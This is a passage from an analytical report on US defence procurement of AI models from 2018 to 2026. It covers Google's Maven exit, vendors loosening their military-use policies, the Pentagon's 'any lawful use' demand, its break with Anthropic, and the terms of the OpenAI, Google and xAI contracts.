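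Four and a half years after Google announced its exit from Maven, it had a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, with the same formal standing as rivals that had never promised not to build AI for weapons. Google's own promise was still in force, so this is strong evidence against the claim that defence procurement excludes safety-focused companies.

The value of Google's place on JWCC is less certain. AFP's *Pentagon awards $9 bn in cloud computing deals to four firms* (2022) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson describing the program as "four contracts with a shared ceiling of $9 billion". The Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000 and declined to reveal how many orders each had received, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. MeriTalk (2025) reported that orders had reached $2.7 billion by 2025, about half of it for unclassified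 work. The orders are unlikely to have been split equally, since Amazon and Microsoft began with higher clearances, but an equal share for Google would be $675 million, 45 times what it expected from the first Maven contract.

Google did receive some of this work. In December 2025 the Navy announced JWCC orders for Google and Oracle (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*). Google had even returned to military image analysis. In 2023 Poulson reported that it had a small contract to sell AI for processing aerial imagery to the Pentagon and the Army National Guard, though the AI's use on the battlefield was unclear.

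JWCC is much weaker evidence on whether the Pentagon favours permissive companies. A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power, and a promise not to build AI weapons matters little to a customer who wants to store personnel files. The Pentagon had no reason to penalise Google for a limit that barely affected what it was buying, whereas limits on an AI model apply to the product itself.

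### How vendors loosened their policies

Four large AI developers relaxed their rules on military or intelligence use between January 2024 and February 2025, some much more than others.

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | The military category disappeared, but users still could not "develop or use weapons" |
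| Anthropic, June 2024 | Its general usage policy applied, with no published exception for intelligence agencies | Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", but the ban on designing or using weapons remained |
| Meta, November 2024 | The policy for its Llama models banned "military, warfare" and espionage uses | The public ban remained, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
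| Google, February 2025 | It would not pursue weapons meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that broke international norms | The list of forbidden applications disappeared, and Google promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

Google went furthest, because it replaced a promise about its own conduct with a general standard. OpenAI stopped banning military customers but still banned a type of use, so its rules allowed the armed forces to buy its models for paperwork or cyber defence. Anthropic and Meta kept their general policies but wrote exceptions for particular customers. Anthropic's exceptions were narrow at first but covered offensive cyber operations by January 2026.

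All four companies had something to gain from defence work, and OpenAI came close to saying so. It said its new policy was meant to make the rules clearer, but added that some national security uses fitted its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity work it was already doing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A flat ban on military use was awkward for a company already working with the Pentagon. Anthropic's exceptions similarly opened a market that its general policy had partly closed.

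The commercial motive is weaker for Meta, because agencies can use Llama, an open-weight model, for free. Meta presented its exception as a contribution to American leadership in AI. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an older version of Llama for military use. A written ban on an open model restrains only those who choose to obey it, so Meta had been forbidding the US military from using Llama while being unable to stop China's military from doing so.

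Google also gave rivalry between states as a reason. In the post announcing its new principles, Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in which democracies should lead. A company that wanted Pentagon money would have good reason to write the same thing. But the Pentagon wanted AI largely because it feared falling behind China, so a commercial motive is hard to separate from a concern about that rivalry.

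The war in Ukraine probably made the changes easier to defend. Maven's reputation within the US military rose after Russia's invasion in February 2022, when an Army corps used it to find possible targets and passed their locations to Ukrainian forces. Kraus writes that the corps sent 267 locations on its busiest day. Opponents of military AI at Google had been thinking of American drone strikes, and now the same programme was helping a country defend itself. But OpenAI changed its policy almost two years after the invasion and Google almost three, so the war can't explain the timing.

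The change of administration only partly explains the timing. Google dropped its weapons pledge about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the other three companies had changed their rules under Joe Biden, whose administration also wanted more AI in national security. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum directing agencies to speed up their use of the most advanced models, and Meta announced its exception less than two weeks later.

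Employee pressure on the companies also appears to have weakened. In 2018, Google gave up the Project Maven contract after thousands of employees signed a petition and a number resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compares that episode with a later protest over another Pentagon contract and finds that employees now appear to have limited leverage. This makes it easier for a company to drop a ban on military work, even if the contracts are no larger than before.

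The prospect of contracts was probably part of the reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google loosened their limits on military work. But the companies did not present the changes as a response to a Pentagon demand, and Google made its change nearly a year before the order for "any lawful use" terms. If competition weakened these limits, it did so through the companies' hopes of future business. This fits the economic argument but also makes it hard to test, because a company that had sincerely changed its mind about military work would have acted in much the same way.

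### Anthropic reaches the classified networks

Anthropic entered the most sensitive part of this market before its competitors, with usage limits in force. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models) to deploy its models on classified networks.

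Anthropic reached classified networks through its partners. Palantir already ran software on those networks, and both partners held government security approvals, so Anthropic did not need to build its own secure service, which might have taken years. The partnership also meant that Palantir decided which models to offer on its AI platform, and defence users chose from those that the network's security rules allowed. On classified networks, they had very few options.

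Palantir's platform connected Claude to the Maven Smart System, where officers could use language models to query intelligence in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of the programme, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Some accounts from 2025 also mention versions of OpenAI's and Meta's models in Maven, so Claude may not have been the only language model there. The Pentagon still depended heavily on Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that fitting other models into classified systems took a lot of work.

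Anthropic, a company founded to put safety first, was thus supplying the programme that Google had left after its staff rebelled, and it continued to do so until the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven in 2026. Anthropic's terms excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they allowed this work because Maven leaves the decision to strike with a person. That decision can be quick, and one officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Anthropic's terms still permitted such use. They were stricter than those of a vendor that accepted every use, but less strict than the 2018 petition at Google, where many protesters wanted no part in warfare at all.

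Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, three months after the Pentagon started using it. The company said the models refused less often when given classified material and understood intelligence documents better. Anthropic removed obstacles for its government customers but kept its two main prohibitions, which suggests that it expected to compete on how useful the models were.

In July 2025 Anthropic received a Pentagon agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. It was to develop AI "agents", models that carry out tasks in several steps, for a range of military work. CSIS notes that the Pentagon had accepted both prohibitions before it asked for their removal in 2026. Trump's appointees already ran the department when it made the award, so a change of administration cannot explain why it objected in 2026 to terms it had accepted in 2025.

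The equal ceilings are limited evidence that the Pentagon did not penalise Anthropic for its restrictions. The Pentagon seems to have wanted to try several suppliers at once, so identical ceilings do not mean that it rated their offers equally. A restriction also matters little to a buyer until the buyer wants to do what it forbids. If nobody at the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon in 2025, officials could sign Anthropic's terms without giving anything up, and the restriction penalty, as the term is used in the earlier example, may have been close to zero.

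There were signs that this would not last. By September 2025 Anthropic was in conflict with the administration over the company's surveillance policy, which hindered work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Some of this hostility was about Anthropic's politics and support for AI regulation, and had little to do with what its contracts allowed.

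### What decided contracts before 2026

Security approvals explain these outcomes better than permissiveness does. Google's certifications were too low for parts of JEDI in 2018, regardless of its principles. Anthropic set more limits than most of its rivals but got ahead of them in 2024 because its partners could put Claude on a classified network. Meta had relaxed its rules for the whole US national security establishment, yet it was not among the four companies that received awards in July 2025. Relaxing the rules did not guarantee a contract, though the Pentagon may have passed over Meta because it could use Llama for free.

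The evidence against exclusion is stronger. Google left Maven, published a ban on weapons work and still won a place on JWCC. It chose to give up money and influence in one programme, and the Pentagon did not respond by excluding it from others. One company's history cannot prove that refusing was always safe. Start-ups that depended on defence work would have had much more to lose than Google did, and any that dropped their limits before bidding would have left no public trace.

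Some evidence already supported the third part of the claim, about the spread of permissive terms. Within 13 months, four major developers had moved towards such terms without the Pentagon having to insist, and none had moved back by the end of 2025. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI platform, that December with Google's Gemini as the first model.

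## The "any lawful use" demand and the break with Anthropic, January to March 2026

The Pentagon was already negotiating to add Claude to GenAI.mil when it launched the platform with Gemini. In those talks, which began in autumn 2025, officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to allow "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The demand came a few months before Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, to which *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the conflict. The memo extended the demand to every AI contract.

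### What Hegseth ordered

On 9 January, Hegseth signed the six-page memo to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). Most of it is about speed. Hegseth set up seven priority projects with monthly progress reports, ordered offices to share their data, and wanted each new commercial model in use within 30 days of its public release. He dealt with the limits vendors set on the use of their models in two sentences near the end, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

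He wrote that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to make an "any lawful use" clause standard in all the department's contracts for AI services.

A vendor could sign the clause and still ship a model that refuses some requests. The instruction about models free of usage policy constraints may rule this out. Tillipman thinks it can reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so the department would avoid a model that refuses lawful requests because of its maker's policy. This reading is plausible but stretches the wording, since a usage policy is normally a written document and Hegseth did not mention filters or trained refusals. In the previous sentence, however, he did object to models with ideological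 "tuning", which is a matter of training.

Hegseth did not define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disagreements about it. Tillipman points out that in practice the government interprets the law first, and often alone, because a contractor's remedies come long after the event. Defense One (2026) noted that under the clause, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

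The memo changed permissiveness from something the Pentagon might prefer into a condition of sale. Hegseth named two "primary" criteria for choosing models, objectivity and fast delivery of new versions. A buyer can trade criteria against each other, for example by accepting a slower vendor with a better product, but it can't trade away a mandatory clause. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the Pentagon only subtracted $25 million from vendor A's score for keeping its ban, so A could still win if its model was good enough. Under the January rule, the Pentagon would not score A at all until it signed the clause.

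However, the Pentagon could have made an exception to the rule for a vendor it needed. The rule rested on Hegseth's order, not a statute, and the same memo created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive non-statutory requirements. Pentagon negotiators also kept exchanging draft language with Anthropic for almost two months.

### Who joined GenAI.mil

When the department launched GenAI.mil on 9 December, it cleared the platform for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and suggested using it for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, according to Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. In January Hegseth made it one of his seven priority projects and said it should give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth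 Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted those staff "using the max capabilities" of the companies' models.

The Pentagon also brought in OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth announced the addition of Grok in January while attacking "woke AI". Of the four companies with $200 million agreements, only Anthropic did not reach terms. Hegseth later told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. One would expect this pattern if the Pentagon selected for permissiveness.

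But GenAI.mil was mostly an office tool at this stage, and the more sensitive work ran on Claude. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud until early 2026. Defence staff liked it for its ease of use. The Pentagon was therefore relying on Claude for secret operations under the older terms while it was unable to agree terms for using Claude in office work.

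### The talks and the ultimatum

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Michael met the company's leaders on 4 December, and he and Amodei exchanged emails and contract drafts until 4 March.

An argument about missiles became central to the Pentagon's complaint. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration as saying that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every contract draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. Michael later said in a court declaration that the company's leaders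 had told him the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Both sides could be partly right, if Anthropic offered a standing exemption for missile defence and a phone call for unforeseen cases.

On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. In emails quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Michael called the limits "just not workable" and said his department made no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. If so, an exemption for missile defence, which Anthropic considered a real concession, did not address his objection.

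US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Palantir used Claude during the operation, according to Albergotti's sources. An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about Claude's role, and a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern. In March Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of its technology during active operations, which he said the company's terms clearly permitted. He was probably referring to this episode. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

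Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days, until about 5 p.m. on 27 February, to accept all lawful uses, although he had given his own officials until July to insert the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

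Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The Pentagon later dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times and the Atlantic.

The same reporting describes a last attempt at a deal on 27 February. The Pentagon was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate", which Anthropic saw as loopholes. But Michael wanted permission to collect and analyse unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return it asked for a binding promise that the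 commercial data would be off limits, and the Pentagon refused.

President Trump told Hegseth that morning that his post was ready, and published it at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that already depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

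The formal letters that followed were narrower. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received two from Hegseth on 4 March, one under a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The letter under the defence statute barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's national security systems. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that this left contractors free to use Claude for work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

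### The Pentagon's case

An officer who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work and that nobody outside the chain of command can interfere. "Mass" surveillance and "fully" autonomous weapons have no sharp boundaries, so someone has to interpret Anthropic's terms, perhaps during an emergency. Other vendors might set different limits, and a single military system can contain several vendors' models. It is much easier to teach three million people that they may do what the law allows than to teach them each company's policy. If the law is too loose, Congress can tighten it. Michael said that a company can't sell AI to his department and then not "let it do Department of War things".

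His account of the December meeting somewhat supports the argument, because a vendor that grants exceptions by phone is involved in operational decisions, even if it doesn't want to be.

Hegseth went much further and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The court later found that Anthropic's two limits existed only on paper, although Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) had reported that the company enforced them partly through safeguards inside Claude, which would have given it some practical control. The court also saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic said it had proposed contract language disclaiming such a role. The danger of emergency phone calls is a good reason to write exemptions in advance, but a weaker reason to abolish both limits.

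The Pentagon also said it needed tools it could trust. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's attempt to restrict the military had made the company untrustworthy and that it could, in theory, update Claude in a way that endangered national security, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned, so buyers have to trust every vendor to some extent, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth's order to install new models within 30 days of release leaves less time to check any of them. In the same memo, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. That instruction is hard to reconcile with a strict demand for reliability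 from one supplier.

A promise to stay within the law does little to settle a dispute about uses that are already legal. Amodei made this objection in his emails, noting that US law permits some domestic surveillance. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the disagreement had "nothing to do with" the use of surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the accounts of 27 February are right, however, the last obstacle was the Pentagon's insistence on being able to analyse Americans' commercial data. The Pentagon may have had no plan to do so and may have refused a ban on principle, to avoid setting a precedent for the next vendor. Even so, Anthropic could hardly treat surveillance as irrelevant while the Pentagon refused to give up the option.

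### Anthropic's case

Anthropic has seen its models fail more often than any customer has, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserves attention. A manufacturer that believes its product will kill the wrong people should not sell it for that purpose, even to a willing buyer. Amodei did not permanently rule out such weapons, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but said the department had not accepted.

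However, the Pentagon can measure unreliability, and it already tests each version of Claude before use. The argument therefore supports a ban that ends once a model passes an agreed test, but neither of Amodei's public statements proposed such a ban. Anthropic was also willing to let Claude automate missile defence, where mistakes can be fatal too. Its limit must therefore have depended partly on a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and military commanders can reasonably claim that judgement as theirs to make.

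The surveillance limit also had a technical basis. Anthropic thought Claude might gather far more information about Americans than its user had asked for, and so break privacy law by accident. But the company's main argument was that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data. A company has no democratic mandate to fill gaps in the law, but it may decline work it thinks is wrong. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could then hire someone else, and he had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

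The offer of 27 February supports Anthropic's claim that its exceptions were narrow. Anthropic was prepared to assist with intelligence gathered under an existing surveillance statute, and objected to a category of data that the government could buy without a warrant. Amodei also wrote that, to his knowledge, neither exception had held back military use of Claude, and Michael himself said that the terms permitted the operation he complained about. But the exceptions could become more restrictive as military uses of AI change. One of Hegseth's priority projects is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). An exception for fully autonomous weapons might one day rule out a large part of that project.

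### Why the government went beyond ending the contract

Anthropic's refusal to sign is enough to explain why it lost its Pentagon business, but it explains a government-wide ban much less well. The company's two limits had applied since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. In that time the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. It identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026.

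The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after he published his refusal. In his 2 March memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

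The ultimatum of 24 February fits this explanation less well. Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic did not sign, which implies that signing would have prevented it, whatever Amodei had told journalists. The court answered that signing would not have helped, because the government's lawyers later said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. But what Hegseth said at the meeting is probably better evidence of his intentions than an argument lawyers wrote months later. Michael's memo also listed the usage terms and the supposed "approval role", alongside the press campaign, among the reasons for the rising risk. The refusal seems to have been necessary for the designation, while the publicity made officials want to punish the company openly.

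Political hostility helps to explain the breadth of the response. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and his order covered agencies that had no interest in weapons or surveillance. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had described Trump as a "feudal warlord". In a 1,600-word memo to staff, which The Information revealed in March, he attributed the company's treatment to its failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up its limits. He soon apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Politics is less convincing as the main cause because the same administration signed agreements with Anthropic in July and August 2025, after much of this history had taken place.

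The negotiators also disliked each other. During the talks Michael wrote on X that Amodei was a "liar" with a "God-complex". According to New York Times sources cited by The Decoder, Michael favoured Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The Next Web noted that Michael's financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, another competitor. That is a conflict of interest, but it does not prove that the stock influenced him. His later conduct suggests that personal distrust was not decisive. On 4 March, two days after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

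That email is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. It also suggests that the Pentagon might still have accepted some wording on the two limits, which would mean the January rule was more flexible than Hegseth's public position. By his account, no other vendor had raised the same concerns, so there is no other case to show how the government treats a company that refuses quietly.

### How well "safety-focused" fits Anthropic

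Anthropic kept two limits even though it knew it could lose all its government business, which is good evidence that it meant them. Much of its other conduct does not fit its reputation as the company the Pentagon punished for caution.

Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running in the Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets in the US campaign against Iran, which began the day after the break. Anthropic did not try to withdraw Claude. On 5 March Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from the company's engineers, so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". In June he told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people, but that such use would not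 have violated the company's limits.

His reading of the terms is correct, but Anthropic's argument about reliability also applies to uses that its terms allow. If Claude makes too many mistakes to select and attack targets alone, its suggestions are also dangerous when a tired officer approves them one after another. Anthropic refused to allow targeting without a human involved, but accepted considerable risk in targeting with one.

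Anthropic's best-known safety document may also not fully apply to its military models. That document, a new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic tries to train into the model. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so outsiders can't assume that Claude Gov follows it. There may be good reasons for a difference, since an intelligence analyst needs a model that will discuss classified material and weapons. Still, the public knows much less about how Anthropic trains its military models than about how it trains its general-access ones.

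Anthropic published its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened its pause commitment, on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The policy concerns catastrophic risks from building more powerful models, and the Pentagon's demands concerned how it could use existing ones, but the timing made the revision look like a surrender. Even so, Anthropic loosened a central safety commitment in the same week that it held firm on two terms in a defence contract. "Safety-focused" describes those two terms fairly well, but as a description of the company it leaves out the targeting work, the undisclosed training of its military models and the weaker pause commitment.

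## The contracts that went to other vendors, February to December 2026

The Pentagon had agreed a deal for its first alternative to Claude before it broke with Anthropic. On 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a defence official confirmed that xAI had agreed to supply Grok for classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, and Google followed on 27 April. All three accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused, but on different terms, so their contracts are a closer test of whether the Pentagon rewards permissiveness than the break with Anthropic is.

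### What the three companies signed

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has published any of its contract. Quotations from Google's contract come from The Information, as relayed in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautions that the "any lawful government purpose" wording comes from a single anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that a source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios. xAI has disclosed the least and did not respond to Axios.

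The Intercept also sued the government and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four labs took on much the same work in 2025. Each, including Anthropic, agreed to refine its models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of its own future products. The important differences came in 2026, when the Pentagon extended the work to classified networks. The government has so far released only OpenAI's contract for that stage.

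| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Confirmed 23 February 2026 | 27 February 2026, amended 2 March | 27 April 2026 |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Accepted | Accepted, as "all lawful purposes" | Accepted, reportedly as "any lawful government purpose" |
| Stated prohibitions | None public | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; independent direction of autonomous weapons, and other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
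| Who interprets them | Not public | In practice the Pentagon first; OpenAI says it can terminate after a breach | The Pentagon; Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions |
| Technical safeguards kept | Not public | OpenAI says it has full control of its filters and monitoring | Google must help adjust its filters at the government's request |
| Hosting | Classified systems; details not public | Cloud only, according to OpenAI | Classified networks; details not public |
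| Value | No separate figure; 2025 ceiling of $200 million | No separate figure; 2025 ceiling of $200 million | No separate figure; 2025 ceiling of $200 million |

### OpenAI's claim to have kept the same limits

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring, and claims that its agreement protects them better than Anthropic's original contract did. According to OpenAI, other labs had weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI would instead run its own "safety stack", the filters and other controls around a model. It would update the classifiers that detect forbidden uses and check for itself that nobody crossed the red lines. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside government staff.

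The comparison with Anthropic has some force, because Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms and the company could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. A filter, unlike a contract term, can stop a forbidden request before anyone acts on the answer. But in mid-February Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work. OpenAI says it will not remove "key technical safeguards". Both can be true if the lifted guardrails were not key ones, but outsiders cannot tell which safeguards OpenAI counts as key.

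Critics reply that the customer decides what is lawful. Tillipman points out that OpenAI's contract bases its limits on laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets, whereas Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce. The usual statute on contract disputes does not apply to an other transaction agreement, so in a dispute OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, but that would withdraw the whole model, and only after the disputed use had happened.

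Tillipman considers the safety stack possibly the most meaningful protection in the deal. But its survival depends partly on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate it. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Altman was relying on a lead in quality to outweigh the restriction penalty described in the earlier example, and OpenAI would have to renew that lead with each generation of models.

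OpenAI changed the contract within three days. The new language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department "understands" this to cover deliberate tracking with personal information bought commercially. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Altman's wording was weaker; he wrote that such use would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

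Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, including a user boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. If she is right, customer pressure led to a tighter limit on military use while the Pentagon was demanding looser ones. Altman admitted that the original deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The amendment complicates any simple account of the break with Anthropic, whose talks had reportedly failed on 27 February over this same kind of commercial data. Three days later the Pentagon added a limit on such data to a rival's contract. The concession may be smaller than it looks, because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" qualify the limit. If an analyst ran a model over purchased location records to find a foreign agent's contacts, and the results described the movements of thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could argue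 that it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

The Pentagon may also have been more willing to agree to a limit with OpenAI because OpenAI let the Pentagon interpret the terms. The Pentagon's offer to Anthropic in the final week did include some of Anthropic's language on surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI says it asked for its terms to be available to every lab and urged the government to settle with Anthropic.

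All of this is hard to check. In March The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets and was in effect asking for trust. Contract papers the outlet later obtained partly support OpenAI. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands and includes a section called "System Oversight". The government redacted that whole section, so it might give OpenAI real control or almost none. The xAI and Google papers have no such section, but The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' classified agreements.

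Another document in the release suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in an updated version of OpenAI's contract, according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. In a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon released an early draft by mistake. A government lawyer confirmed that the version containing the phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

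OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since drafts of a contract can carry the same number as the final text. But the company agrees that the department proposed the phrase, which supports Tillipman's broader reading of Hegseth's January memo.

### Google's contract in April

Google's contract covers similar subjects in weaker language. The parties agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Lawyers generally read "should" as advice and "shall", the word in OpenAI's surveillance clause, as a duty. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The text is broader than the excerpts OpenAI published in one respect, since it explicitly mentions target selection.

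Axios described Google's deal as more permissive than OpenAI's, mainly because of the technical safeguards. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its own at the government's request. Google says it remains committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

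The timing may explain some of the difference. OpenAI finished its talks on the day the Pentagon was cutting off the only frontier model on its classified networks. The Pentagon had been pressing to speed up the talks, and four days earlier one source had told Axios that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal". By late April the Pentagon had signed xAI and OpenAI, so it needed Google less and was better placed to insist on looser terms. Google may also have asked for less.

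Google had nevertheless withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest in February after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg. The contest was to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. In what appears to be the same contest, OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Among the frontier labs, only xAI made a full bid, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

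Google and OpenAI won classified agreements after this. The Pentagon apparently tolerated a supplier that declined a particular job, as it had after Google left Project Maven. But it would not accept a limit from Anthropic on how it could use a model it had already bought.

### The eight companies of 1 May

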